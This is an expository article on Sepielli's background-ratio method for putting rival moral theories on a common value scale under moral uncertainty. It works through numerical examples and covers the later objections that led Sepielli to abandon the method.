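# Sepielli's background-ratio method for comparing value across moral theories

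## Why expected value needs a common unit across moral theories

Sepielli's background-ratio method is a procedure for putting rival moral theories on a single scale of value. Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher, proposed it in the 2009 paper *What To Do When You Don't Know What To Do* and had given it up by 2010. The method addresses moral uncertainty, the problem of how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Many writers on the problem want the person to weigh how much is at stake on each theory, as well as how likely each theory is to be true. This requires a way to compare the stakes across theories. Sepielli based the comparison on what the theories already agree about. Where the ratios between differences in value are the same on two theories, he proposed treating those differences as equal in size.

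### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do in either case and still not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

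Catholic theologians argued over a version of the question of how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits were more permissive. Secular philosophers took up the question again late in the twentieth century. Some of them think a person ought to do what the true morality requires, whatever she believes about morality. Sepielli's method is useful only to those who reject that view.

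Sepielli objects to the rule of doing whatever is most probably right, because an act that is probably right may be terribly wrong if it is wrong. *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of an asteroid. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it will strike the Earth and wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device would turn it aside. We should build the device, even though there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the money will be wasted. Sepielli asks whether moral claims can guide our actions in the same way, so that a person might avoid killing animals for food because there is some chance that it is gravely wrong.

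The usual way to make this exact is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person's *credence* in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a theory is how strongly that theory favours it (Sepielli's own word is "value"). Multiply the option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, and add up the results:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

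Here C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T₁. The person should choose an option with the highest total.

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) illustrates the rule with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. On either view, curing Greg completely is worth 100 and curing him almost completely is worth 99. If chimpanzees' welfare counts, curing one is worth 100 and half-curing one is worth 50. These values give the following totals.

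| Option | Chimpanzees do not count (0.5) | Chimpanzees count (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the drug has the highest expected value, even though Susan can be certain that it is not the best option. On one view she should give all of it to Greg, and on the other she should give all of it to the chimpanzees. She would therefore never split it if she followed the rule of doing what is most probably right.

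MacAskill and colleagues argue that the same rule should apply to moral doubts as to ordinary ones. Even if basic moral truths are necessary truths, it can make sense to assign them probabilities. The truth about the thousandth digit of π is also necessary, but someone who doesn't know the digit should still be willing to pay ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. They also imagine a woman, Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which would be a bizarre requirement.

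### What a theory's numbers mean

The table about Susan assumes that Greg's cure is worth 100 in both columns. MacAskill could stipulate that, but real moral theories do not include numerical values, and whoever assigns them has some freedom in choosing them.

How much freedom depends on what the theory tells us. Suppose it tells us more than the order of the options, and also how the gaps between them compare: that the gap between A and B, say, is twice the gap between B and C. Its choiceworthiness then has an *interval scale*, on which ratios of differences have meaning but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the familiar example. The step from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18), though every number has changed. In general, if the function CW represents a theory correctly,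 so does

kCW + c

for any positive number k and any number c. Multiplying by k changes the unit and adding c moves the zero. Neither touches anything the theory is committed to.

We can construct such a scale from a theory's ranking of gambles. Suppose that, on some theory, A is better than B and B is better than C. We can assign 1 to A and 0 to C, though any two numbers would do if A's is higher. To find B's number, we compare getting B for certain with a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The gamble is better than B when p is close to 1 and worse when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the two are equally good, and that value is B's number. If it is 0.5, B lies halfway between A and C. If it is 0.75, the gap between B and C is three times the gap between A and B.

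John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works for any ranking of gambles that meets a few conditions. Roughly, the ranking must be complete and transitive, a small enough chance of any option, however good or bad, must be possible to trade off, and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not reverse their order. They were writing about preference, but the mathematics also applies to choiceworthiness. The numbers given to A and C at the start are still free choices, and we cannot determine them by adding more gambles. These two choices correspond to k and c in the formula.

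Some moral theories may not supply even an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kantianism, which sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, but doesn't specify whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Such theories provide no values for the expected-value formula to average. The difficulty that Sepielli's method addresses arises even for theories that do supply an interval scale.

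### How the choice of unit decides the matter

Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in T1, on which X is better than Y by 5, and credence 0.4 in T2, on which Y is better than X by 18. If we use the raw numbers, T1 contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 in favour of X and T2 contributes 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 in favour of Y, so Y has the higher expected value by 4.2.

Dividing all of T2's numbers by 3 doesn't change the theory. A third option Z that was halfway between X and Y, at 9 out of 18, is still halfway, at 3 out of 6, and T2 ranks every gamble as before. But T2 now contributes only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so X wins by 3 to 2.4.

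| T2's numbers | Y's lead on T2 | Weighted lead for Y | Weighted lead for X on T1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 18 | 7.2 | 3 | Y |
| Multiplied by 5/12 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Divided by 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 3 | X |

The advice has reversed because the *exchange rate* changed, although the person's credences and both theories stayed the same. The exchange rate is the number of units on one theory's scale that equal one unit on the other's. She should choose Y if one of T2's original units equals more than 5/12 of a T1 unit, and X if it equals less. *Normalising* the two theories means fixing this rate, which gives them a common unit.

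Changing a theory's zero point, unlike changing its unit, cannot change how the options rank. Adding 100 to all of T2's numbers raises the expected choiceworthiness of every option by 40. An *intertheoretic comparison*, as the term is used here, is therefore a claim about how large a value difference on one theory is relative to a value difference on another. It doesn't require knowing whether X is better on T1 than Y is on T2.

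Some decisions depend less on the exact exchange rate than the choice between X and Y does. Susan should split the drug as long as one unit on the view that counts chimpanzees is worth between 1/99 of a unit and 99 units on the other view, so even a very rough rate would be enough to advise her. But if there is no rate at all, there is nothing to estimate even roughly, and the sum is as meaningless as an average of 9 inches and 14 degrees Celsius, a comparison from *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*.

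Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, derives expected-value maximisation from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a Pareto condition, which makes the overall ranking follow the theories where they agree. But his basic theorem presupposes precise comparisons between all the theories, so the derivation does not remove the need for a common unit. Some rules avoid such comparisons, such as following the single theory one finds most likely. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that these rules can prescribe a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

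### The argument that no unit can be right

The arbitrary-unit argument, which MacAskill and colleagues credit to Ittay Nissan-Rozen, is meant to show that there is no true rate between T1 and T2 to discover. To say that the gap in choiceworthiness between A and B equals the gap between B and C on a theory is to say that the theory ranks a guarantee of B exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. A theory's ranking of gambles fixes its numbers only up to the choice of k and c. If choiceworthiness is nothing more than this ranking, then the unit is only a feature of how we write the theory down, and it is meaningless to call a unit on T1 larger than, smaller than, or the same size as a unit on T2.

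Sepielli notes that economists face the same difficulty when they compare well-being between people. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, and a person's preferences determine a scale but not its unit, then we can't tell from two people's preferences whether one gains more from a holiday than the other. Several philosophers, including James Hudson and Edward Gracely, have concluded that differences in choiceworthiness can never be compared across theories. John Broome thinks they almost never can.

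Particular cases seem to support the sceptics. Utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for the badly off. We can describe the prioritarian as agreeing with the utilitarian about the value of gains for the well off and valuing gains for the badly off more, or as agreeing about the badly off and valuing gains for the well off less. Both descriptions fit, but they give different exchange rates between the two theories.

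Sometimes a natural-looking exchange rate between theories has absurd implications. Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, considers a person torn between total utilitarianism, which values the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. Suppose a unit of total happiness equals a unit of average happiness, and the person can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. On the average view, the loss is half of the original average. On the total view, the gain is 6 billion times that average, since 24 billion people at half the level have as much happiness as 12 billion at the old one. She must therefore choose the larger population unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure of the average view. The example shows that a matching name ("a unit of happiness") is a poor reason for adopting a common unit,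 though it doesn't prove that the two theories have none.

### Where comparison seems obvious

There are also pairs of theories that almost anyone would readily compare. MacAskill and colleagues describe two forms of utilitarianism that share an account of welfare and require maximising its sum. Humans-only utilitarianism counts only human welfare, while all-sentient utilitarianism counts the welfare of all sentient creatures. The two theories agree about every choice that affects only human beings, and it seems plain that saving a human life matters exactly as much on one as on the other, so the exchange rate between them is one to one.

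Suppose that only humans matter on one moral theory, while all sentient beings matter on another. Saving one person has a value of 1 on both theories, and sparing a large flock of hens from misery has a value of 0 on the first and 10 on the second. With credence split evenly, the expected value is 5 for the hens and 1 for the person. If we divide the second theory's values by 100, the ratios within it stay the same, but the expected value becomes 0.05 for the hens and 0.505 for the person. This second calculation implies that human lives matter only a hundredth as much if animals count as they do if animals don't. Hardly anyone who came to doubt that only humans matter would have that in mind. Yet the two theories' rankings of gambles fit both calculations equally well, so according to the arbitrary-unit argument, we have no basis for preferring the first.

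People make comparisons of the same kind in everyday moral talk. They say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights than if they do not, or that Laura once thought stealing from big companies mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. A sceptic can say that these remarks are only about rank, and that Laura now ranks theft as worse than lying, perhaps, without comparing how wrong it is on her old and new views. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rank alone cannot explain why people hedge. It seems reasonable for a person who is fairly unsure about animal rights to skip the factory-farmed chicken even if she thinks it slightly more likely that eating it would be the better choice, and this makes sense only if she is comparing how much is at stake on each side.

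They conclude that the arbitrary-unit argument proves too much, since it would rule out the easy comparisons along with the hard ones. That seems right, but the easy cases involve theories that differ on a single point, and they do not help with comparing utilitarianism with Kant's theory. The easy cases do cast doubt on the premise that there is nothing more to choiceworthiness than a theory's ranking of gambles. If humans-only and all-sentient utilitarianism share a unit, something other than their two rankings must determine it.

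An account of intertheoretic comparison therefore has to supply an exchange rate precise enough to tell a person with credence in T1 and T2 which side of 5/12 she is on, and a reason why that rate is correct. The reason is harder to find. At least one of the two theories is false, and it is not clear what could make a quantity on a false theory larger or smaller than a quantity on a true one, or how anybody would find out. The rate could be set by convention, for instance by declaring that the distance from the worst option to the best is the same on every theory. Sepielli objects that such a rule imposes a comparison without showing how the differences compared beforehand, and that what a person ought to do would then depend partly on which convention she had picked. He wanted the rate to come from the theories themselves. The exchange rate between the two utilitarianisms seems to be fixed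 only by what they agree about, which suggests looking for the rate there.

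## How shared ratios are turned into a common unit

Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, starts from the doubts of a person who is torn between two actions and may have no moral theory in mind. He works with the person's credences in what he calls *practical comparatives*, which are claims that one action is better than another. Whole theories come in later, mostly when other people restate the method.

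### Comparatives, conditionals and the background ranking

Suppose that Nora's aunt is dying and asks whether her estranged son has forgiven her. He hasn't. Nora has credence 0.6 that telling the truth is better than a comforting lie, and credence 0.4 that the lie is better. In the expected-value sum, these credences take the place of credences in theories. With only two actions, she should tell the truth if

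C(truth is better) × (truth's lead if it is better) > C(lie is better) × (lie's lead if it is better).

The two leads belong to different suppositions, only one of which can be true, so the choice of unit is arbitrary again. Sepielli calls this the Problem of Value Difference Comparisons.

Sepielli solves this problem with a second kind of belief, the *practical conditional*. This is a belief that if one action is better than another, such as telling the truth rather than lying, then certain other actions rank in a particular order, with the gaps between them in particular proportions. If a person accepts the same ranking whether she supposes that the truth is better or that the lie is, she has a *background ranking*. She can then use it to measure how much better the truth would be on the first supposition and how much better the lie would be on the second.

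Nora's background might consist of three actions that have nothing to do with her aunt: curing three strangers of a painful illness, curing one, and curing none. She thinks the gap between three cures and one is twice the gap between one and none, whichever comparative is true. She also thinks that if telling the truth at the bedside is better than lying, it is better by 1.25 times the gap between three cures and one, or two and a half cures. If lying is better, it is better by 1.5 times that gap, or three cures. Telling the truth then scores 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 and lying scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so Nora should tell the truth.

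The sum is valid only if a cure is worth as much on one supposition as on the other. Nora's conditionals don't establish this, because they only give proportions. Everything, including cures, might matter twice as much if the lie is better, and the lie would then have the higher score, 2.4. Sepielli's method rules this out by treating gaps that are equal in proportion as equal in size.

### The ratio rule

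MacAskill and colleagues state this step as a rule about two theories and any three particular options A, B and C. If

[CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)] / [CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)] = [CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)] / [CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)],

then

CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(A) − CW₂(B).

The rule needs three options because any two theories that both rank A above B already agree about that pair as far as an interval scale allows. With a third option, the theories can also agree or disagree about the ratio between the differences in value.

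The first equation makes sense even if each theory has only an interval scale. Suppose T1 gives A, B and C the values 10, 6 and 4, while T2 gives them 30, 18 and 12. The ratio of the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C is 4/2 on T1 and 12/6 on T2, so it is 2 on both, whatever units and zero points we use. In each theory's ranking of gambles, this ratio means that B is exactly as good as a gamble with one chance in three of A and two chances in three of C.

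Unlike the first equation, the second has to be read as a claim about the sizes that the numbers stand for, because as arithmetic about the numbers just given it would mean that 4 equals 12. Making it true requires rescaling one of the theories, in this case by dividing T2's numbers by 3. One T1 unit therefore equals three of T2's original units.

The rate settles the choice between X and Y, in which the person has credence 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2.

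| | T1 | T2 as given | T2 divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Lead in the choice between X and Y | X by 5 | Y by 18 | Y by 6 |
| Lead multiplied by credence | 3 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

X scores higher, 3 to 2.4. One T2 unit is worth 1/3 of a T1 unit, below the 5/12 at which the advice would change.

We can reach the same answer without rescaling by expressing each lead as a multiple of the gap between A and B on the same theory. X's lead on T1 is 5/4, or 1.25 gaps, and Y's lead on T2 is 18/12, or 1.5 gaps. Weighted by credence, these come to 0.75 and 0.6. Multiplying all of T2's numbers by a hundred would multiply both the 18 and the 12, leaving the lead at 1.5 gaps, so the arbitrary choice of unit doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on how large the disputed choice is relative to the background on each theory. If T2 had given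 A, B and C the values 20, 12 and 8, the background ratio would still have been 2, but Y's lead would have been 18/8, or 2.25 gaps, and Y would have won by 0.9 to 0.75.

The rule must also require that the two theories rank the three options in the same order. Otherwise, a theory that gave A, B and C the values 4, 8 and 10 would match T1, because its ratio is −4/−2, which is also 2. But it ranks the options in the opposite order from T1, so no change of unit could make its differences equal to T1's. MacAskill and colleagues' definition of "the same interval-scale structure" includes this condition. It says that two theories have the same structure if there are constants k and c, with k greater than 0, such that CW₂(A) = k × CW₁(A) + c for every option A. For T1 and T2, this holds among A, B and C with k = 3 and c = 0. Under the ratio rule, k reflects only a difference in how we have written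 the two theories down.

### From equal proportions to equal sizes

When two theories agree on the ratios of value differences between background options, someone who applies the ratio rule always assumes that the differences are the same size in both theories and are only expressed in different units. But the ratios would also match if one theory were an *amplified* version of the other, at least over those options, with every difference larger by the same factor. Similarly, two maps that agree on every ratio of distances may show the same town at different scales, or two towns with the same street plan, one twice as large as the other.

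The assumption gives the expected verdict where comparison seems easiest, which counts in its favour. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which counts both present and future people, with a form of utilitarianism that counts only people who exist now. They find it obvious that the two theories attach the same importance to any choice that affects only present people. On both theories, the difference in value between saving three present people and saving one is twice the difference between saving one and saving none, so the ratio rule equates these differences across the theories.

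The rule also allows more to be at stake on one theory than on another. One example compares humans-only utilitarianism with a version of all-sentient utilitarianism on which an animal's life has half the value of a human's. Worlds with no animals and 0, 50 and 100 humans can serve as the background, and the rule then sets the value of a human life at 1 on both theories. Adding 800 animals to the world with 100 humans leaves its value at 100 on the first theory but raises it to 500 on the second. MacAskill and colleagues consider this the natural comparison.

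When theories are less closely related, the rule can turn a question that looks hopeless into one about the content of a single theory. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines someone who could kill one person to save several others, and who is split evenly between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent. If she ought to kill only when doing so would save at least seven people, Tarsney asks how anyone could show that the threshold is seven rather than six or twelve.

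The ratio rule doesn't help with a prohibition that no number of lives can outweigh, but it can help with a milder theory on which saving K lives would just make up for one killing. Suppose that this theory, like utilitarianism, values each additional life saved equally when nobody has to be killed. The two theories then agree on the ratios among saving three people, one and none, so the rule equates the value of a rescue on both. Killing one person to save n is worth n − 1 rescues on utilitarianism and n − K on the milder theory. With equal credence in each theory, killing one to save n and doing nothing have the same expected value when n = (K + 1)/2. A person can therefore work out this threshold from how bad killing is, compared with failing to save, on the milder theory. The threshold is seven if K is 13, six if K is 11 and twelve if K is 23.

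All of this depends on whether a rescue is worth the same on both theories. Tarsney gives a case in which a similar assumption looks doubtful. Someone thinks that if moral realism is true, so that value exists independently of our attitudes, only pleasure has value in itself. She also thinks that if realism is false, morality can only be the pursuit of whatever we happen to value in a distinctively moral way, which includes friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. Tarsney sees no obvious reason why a given amount of pleasure should have the same value on both views. But the two views could agree about the proportions between the values of a lot of pleasure, a little and none, and under the ratio rule each amount would then have the same value on both.

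In the easy cases, the theories share more than ratios. Humans-only and all-sentient utilitarianism also share an explanation of why a human life matters, which seems to be why it is natural to think that a human life matters equally on both. The matching ratios may be only a sign of this shared explanation. If so, the rule is reliable when the theories share such an explanation, but unsupported when their ratios match for some other reason.

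### Ross's shared background theory

Jacob Ross had made a related proposal in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). He considered two theories of rights that share a background theory of everything else. When neither of two options involves rights, only the background theory applies, so the difference in value between them is the same whichever theory of rights is true. That difference can serve as the unit. If violating a certain right is as bad as losing ten of these units on one theory of rights and forty on the other, the violation is four times as serious on the second.

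MacAskill and colleagues classify Ross's and Sepielli's proposals as common-ground accounts, which base intertheoretic comparisons on something the theories share. Such an account has to explain what it means for theories to share something, and to specify which options differ in value by the same amount on both theories. It also needs a way to identify the same option across theories. Knowing that an option is, for example, the best one on each theory would not be enough.

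They object that neither philosopher explains what makes a difference in value shared between theories, though they find Sepielli clearer than Ross. In the passage they quote, Ross looks for pairs of options for which "we know that the difference between their values is the same" on both theories. He assumes this equality and uses it to set the unit. Sepielli instead offers a test for the equality that anyone can apply to two interval scales without considering what either theory is about.

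Sepielli's test requires less than Ross's example provides. In the example, the same theory evaluates the background options on both sides, so their values must match in size as well as proportion. Two theories that pass Sepielli's test may have no common part that evaluates the background options. MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless apply the ratio rule and attribute it to both men. That seems fair to Sepielli but less fair to Ross, whose quoted words don't commit him to inferring equal sizes from equal ratios.

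### Several backgrounds and partial agreement

Nora's case is simpler than most because she has two comparatives, one conditional for each, and a single ranking that holds on both. Sepielli extends the method to people with several comparatives, several conditionals or several background rankings, and to rankings that only partly match.

The method stays much the same with more comparatives and conditionals, though the sum has more terms. Nora might be unsure how much better telling the truth is, if it is better. If she splits her 0.6 credence that it is better equally between its being better by 1.5 cures and by 3.5 cures, telling the truth scores 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.5, which is 1.5 again. A third action, such as changing the subject, would add more comparatives, and she could measure each new difference in cures as before.

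A more serious complication arises when no single background ranking holds on every hypothesis, so the person has to use several. T1 and T2 might match on A, B and C, while T2 and a third theory, T3, match on three different options. The person can then link the rates. If one T1 unit equals three T2 units, and one T2 unit equals two T3 units, one T1 unit must equal six T3 units. But T1 and T3 may also match on other options, and the ratio rule would then give a direct rate between them, which need not be six. Conflicts can arise even between two theories, and they led Sepielli to abandon the method.

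We should expect real moral disagreement to produce rankings that match only in part, which Sepielli calls "partially cocardinal". Add a fourth option, D, with a value of 0 on T1 and 9 on T2. The ratio among A, B and C is still 2 on both theories, but no other three options have the same ratio on both. If the person takes her unit from A, B and C, T2's values become 10, 6, 4 and 3. D is then worse than C by 4 on T1 and by only 1 on T2, so the common unit lets us state how much the theories disagree about D. This approach requires a reason to trust the three options that match over the one that doesn't.

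### A person's beliefs or whole theories

Tarsney, like MacAskill and colleagues, presents the 2009 method as a way to compare theories. The original method uses a person's credences in comparatives and her beliefs about what else would be true if each comparative were true, so she need not have a theory. Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…*, describes uncertainty about what to do in particular cases and uncertainty among moral theories as two forms of the same problem.

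Each version translates easily into the other. A comparative, together with the ranking a person accepts on the supposition that it is true, works like a small theory covering a few actions. A full theory, in turn, implies a comparative for every pair of options it ranks. Sepielli also describes the worry in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* as being about comparing values across competing moral theories. The critics' restatement is therefore reasonable.

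The two versions differ in how many sets of options the ratio rule applies to. Nora has views about three possible acts of healing and one conversation, which yield a single background and a single rate. A complete theory also ranks all the options that nobody has thought about, so two such theories may match on a great many sets of three, and the rule applies to every one of them. Someone who began from her own few beliefs might never come across two sets that gave different rates, but that would be luck. If she then formed views about three more actions, and their gaps also matched in proportion, the rule would apply to them too, and she would have no reason to prefer the first unit just because she had found it first.

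## Where shared ratios give conflicting answers

When two theories match on several sets of three options, the ratio rule can give a different exchange rate for each set. Tarsney reports that Sepielli abandoned the method for this reason in his 2010 dissertation, *Along an Imperfectly Lighted Path* (pp. 180–181). Tarsney and *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* both cite MacAskill for the objection, but MacAskill's thesis came out in February 2014, about four years after Sepielli gave up the method.

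### Nine more years of life

MacAskill and colleagues use utilitarianism and prioritarianism to show the conflict. In their example, Annie and Betty are the same age, and each will live nine more years if she gets a certain drug. A utilitarian can measure the value of a life by the number of years in it. The prioritarian in the example uses the square root of that number, so each further year adds less value than the one before.

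Suppose both women are 16. Saving either of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. On both theories, going from one rescue to two adds as much as going from none to one. The ratio is therefore 1 on both, and the ratio rule makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. Now suppose both women are 64. A rescue is still worth 9 on utilitarianism, but on prioritarianism it is worth only √73 − √64, or about 0.544. The ratio is 1 again, and one prioritarian unit now equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round 0.544 to 0.5, which gives them 18.)

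For people who have lived w years and would gain d more, the rate is

1 prioritarian unit = d / (√(w + d) − √w) = √(w + d) + √w utilitarian units.

The second step works because (√(w + d) − √w) × (√(w + d) + √w) = d. The rate rises with the number of years gained as well as age, so agreeing to use 16-year-olds as the standard wouldn't settle the rate. A drug that gave them 48 more years would produce a rate of 8 + 4 = 12.

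We learn very little from the matching ratios here. Both theories add up value person by person and treat people in the same position alike. On any theory that does this, saving a second person in the same position is worth as much as saving the first, however much each rescue is worth.

The difference between the rates can reverse a decision. Suppose someone with equal credence in the two theories can either give a newborn four years of life or give sixteen more years to a person aged 56 and a quarter. Utilitarianism favours the older person by 16 − 4 = 12. Under prioritarianism, the newborn's gain is √4 − √0 = 2 and the older person's is √72.25 − √56.25 = 1, so it favours the newborn by 1. How many utilitarian units that 1 is worth depends on the age of Annie and Betty, who are not involved in this choice. If they are 16, it is worth 9, and the decision-maker should help the older person.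 If they are 64, it is worth 16.5, and the decision-maker should help the newborn.

### Average and total utilitarianism

In a population of fixed size n, total happiness is n times average happiness. Average and total utilitarianism therefore agree on every ratio of differences among options that leave the population at n. Under the ratio rule, one unit on the average view equals n units on the total view. But the theories also agree on these ratios within a population of any other size, so the rule gives a different exchange rate for each size.

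MacAskill and colleagues consider two extreme ways of putting these theories on one scale. If the stakes are equal in a world with one person, the total view decides almost every practical question about population, because real populations are in the billions. If the stakes are equal in a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people, the average view decides almost all of them. In discussing what to do when theories really are incomparable, they use this example to show how the choice of unit can favour one theory. The ratio rule can also produce both scales.

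Shared ratios also give conflicting answers at more ordinary population sizes. In Hedden's example, halving average happiness raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion. If the original average is a, this is a loss of a/2 on the average view and a gain of 6 billion × a on the total view.

| Population used to set the rate | Average view's loss, in total units | Total view's gain | Choice at equal credence |
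|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion (before) | 3 billion × a | 6 billion × a | Enlarge the population |
| 24 billion (after) | 12 billion × a | 6 billion × a | Leave it as it is |

It is hard to see why the population before the choice should set the rate rather than the population after it. The conflict also doesn't arise because the background ranking was too small, since the two theories agree about every possible distribution of happiness within each population.

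### The conflict in easy cases

The rule also gives conflicting rates for humans-only and all-sentient utilitarianism, the pair that seemed easiest to compare. Worlds without animals gave the natural rate of one to one, but worlds with animals can give an unnatural one. If an animal's life is worth half a human's on the second theory, then an empty world, a world with 50 humans and 100 animals, and a world with 100 humans and 200 animals have values of 0, 50 and 100 on the first theory and 0, 100 and 200 on the second. The ratio of the differences in value between successive worlds is 1 on both theories, so the rule now equates one humans-only unit with two all-sentient units. This means that a human life matters half as much on the second theory as on the first.

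Gambles make the problem more general. MacAskill and colleagues include them among the options that a theory ranks, and a theory needs such rankings to have an interval scale. Take any two options that both theories rank in the same order. An even chance of either lies exactly halfway between them on both theories. The gap between the better option and the gamble therefore equals the gap between the gamble and the worse option, which gives a ratio of 1 on both theories. The rule then makes the gap between the two original options the same size on both theories.

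We can see this effect with T1 and T2 from the earlier example. Option A is worth 10 on T1 and 30 on T2, and option D is worth 0 on T1 and 9 on T2. An even gamble between them is worth 5 on T1 and 19.5 on T2. The gap from A to D is 10 on T1 and 21 on T2, so one T1 unit equals 2.1 T2 units. Options A, B and C gave a rate of 3, which favoured X over Y by 3 to 2.4. At a rate of 2.1, Y's lead of 18 on T2 equals about 8.6 T1 units, or 3.4 after weighting by the credence of 0.4 in T2. Y now wins by 3.4 to 3.

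If gambles count as options, two theories give a single rate for comparing value only if the gaps in value between options that both rank in the same order have the same ratios in both theories. Theories that disagree about anything of moral interest will rarely meet this condition.

### A cycle among three theories

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), raise a different conflict, which needs three theories. Their stated target is Ross's proposal to take the unit from a difference that two theories share, and they cite Sepielli alongside it. We can set out the cycle with three options, P, Q and R. (The theories here are new ones, unrelated to the T1 and T2 above.)

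| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each pair of theories ranks just one pair of options in the same order. Suppose we treat the gap between those options as equal on the two theories, and write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the theories' units. We then have three claims:

- T1 and T2 both rank Q above P, by 1 and by 2, so u₁ = 2u₂.
- T2 and T3 both rank P above R, by 1 and by 2, so u₂ = 2u₃.
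- T3 and T1 both rank R above Q, by 1 and by 2, so u₃ = 2u₁.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three imply that u₁ = 2u₂ = 4u₃ = 8u₁, which is impossible for any nonzero unit.

The case doesn't quite fit Sepielli's ratio rule, which requires three shared options. Ross could also reply that he never said a shared order was enough to make two gaps equal. But adding a fourth option, S, with a value of −1 on all three theories, brings the case under the rule. Q, P and S are then worth 1, 0 and −1 on T1, and 3, 1 and −1 on T2. The ratio of the Q–P gap to the P–S gap is 1 on both theories, so the rule gives u₁ = 2u₂ as before. The same holds for T2 and T3 with P, R and S, and for T3 and T1 with R, Q and S. If we leave gambles aside, each pair of theories matches on only one set of three options, so the conflict doesn't appear until we consider all three theories.

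MacAskill and colleagues describe a cycle in which the theories have more content. One theory values pleasure and knowledge, a second values knowledge and beauty, and a third values beauty and pleasure. On each of the first two, the two goods are worth the same per unit. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. They see nothing irrational in having a credence of one third in each theory. They direct the example at Tarsney's account, which compares theories through the kinds of value they share, but it is also a problem for the ratio rule. Any two of the theories give the same ratio of value differences between 0, 1 and 2 units of the good they share, so the rule makes that good worth the same on both. Together, these comparisons imply that a unit of pleasure on the first theory is worth two units of pleasure on that same theory.

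### Whether the cycle supports scepticism

Gustafsson and Torpman think that choiceworthiness is never comparable across theories. The cycle helps their case if the three claims about units have equal support. We must give up at least one of the claims, and if we have no reason to give up one rather than another, it may seem that we should give up all three.

This argument works against a person whose only reason for the claims is that the options match. In the table she has no other reason, because the theories are just columns of numbers. Real theories also explain why options have the value they do, and those explanations could support one claim more than the others. For example, if T1 and T2 give the same account of why Q is better than P, while T3 and T1 rank R above Q for unrelated reasons, she could drop the third claim and keep the first. The cycle of pleasure, knowledge and beauty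 is harder to resolve this way, because each pair of theories in it shares a whole kind of value.

Even in that case, we would need a further premise to conclude that no theories are comparable just because we cannot compare three of them consistently. Tarsney argues that if some comparisons have a good basis, the failure of others is no reason to stop hedging where we can. He suggests distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty that block comparison from the kinds that don't, and he expects some moral uncertainty to be of the second kind.

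In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) describes Inti, who is unsure whether to eat a fish. She feels that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. She builds two hypotheses from her own intuitions and sets the value of going without the fish at −1 in both. Eating the fish is worth 1 if her feeling is right and −6 if it is a prejudice. With equal credence in each hypothesis, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and abstaining has −1, so she should abstain. The two hypotheses share a unit because she used the same one to construct both. Aboodi contrasts her with a man torn between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer, who has no such unit even if each philosopher gives him a precise function to maximise.

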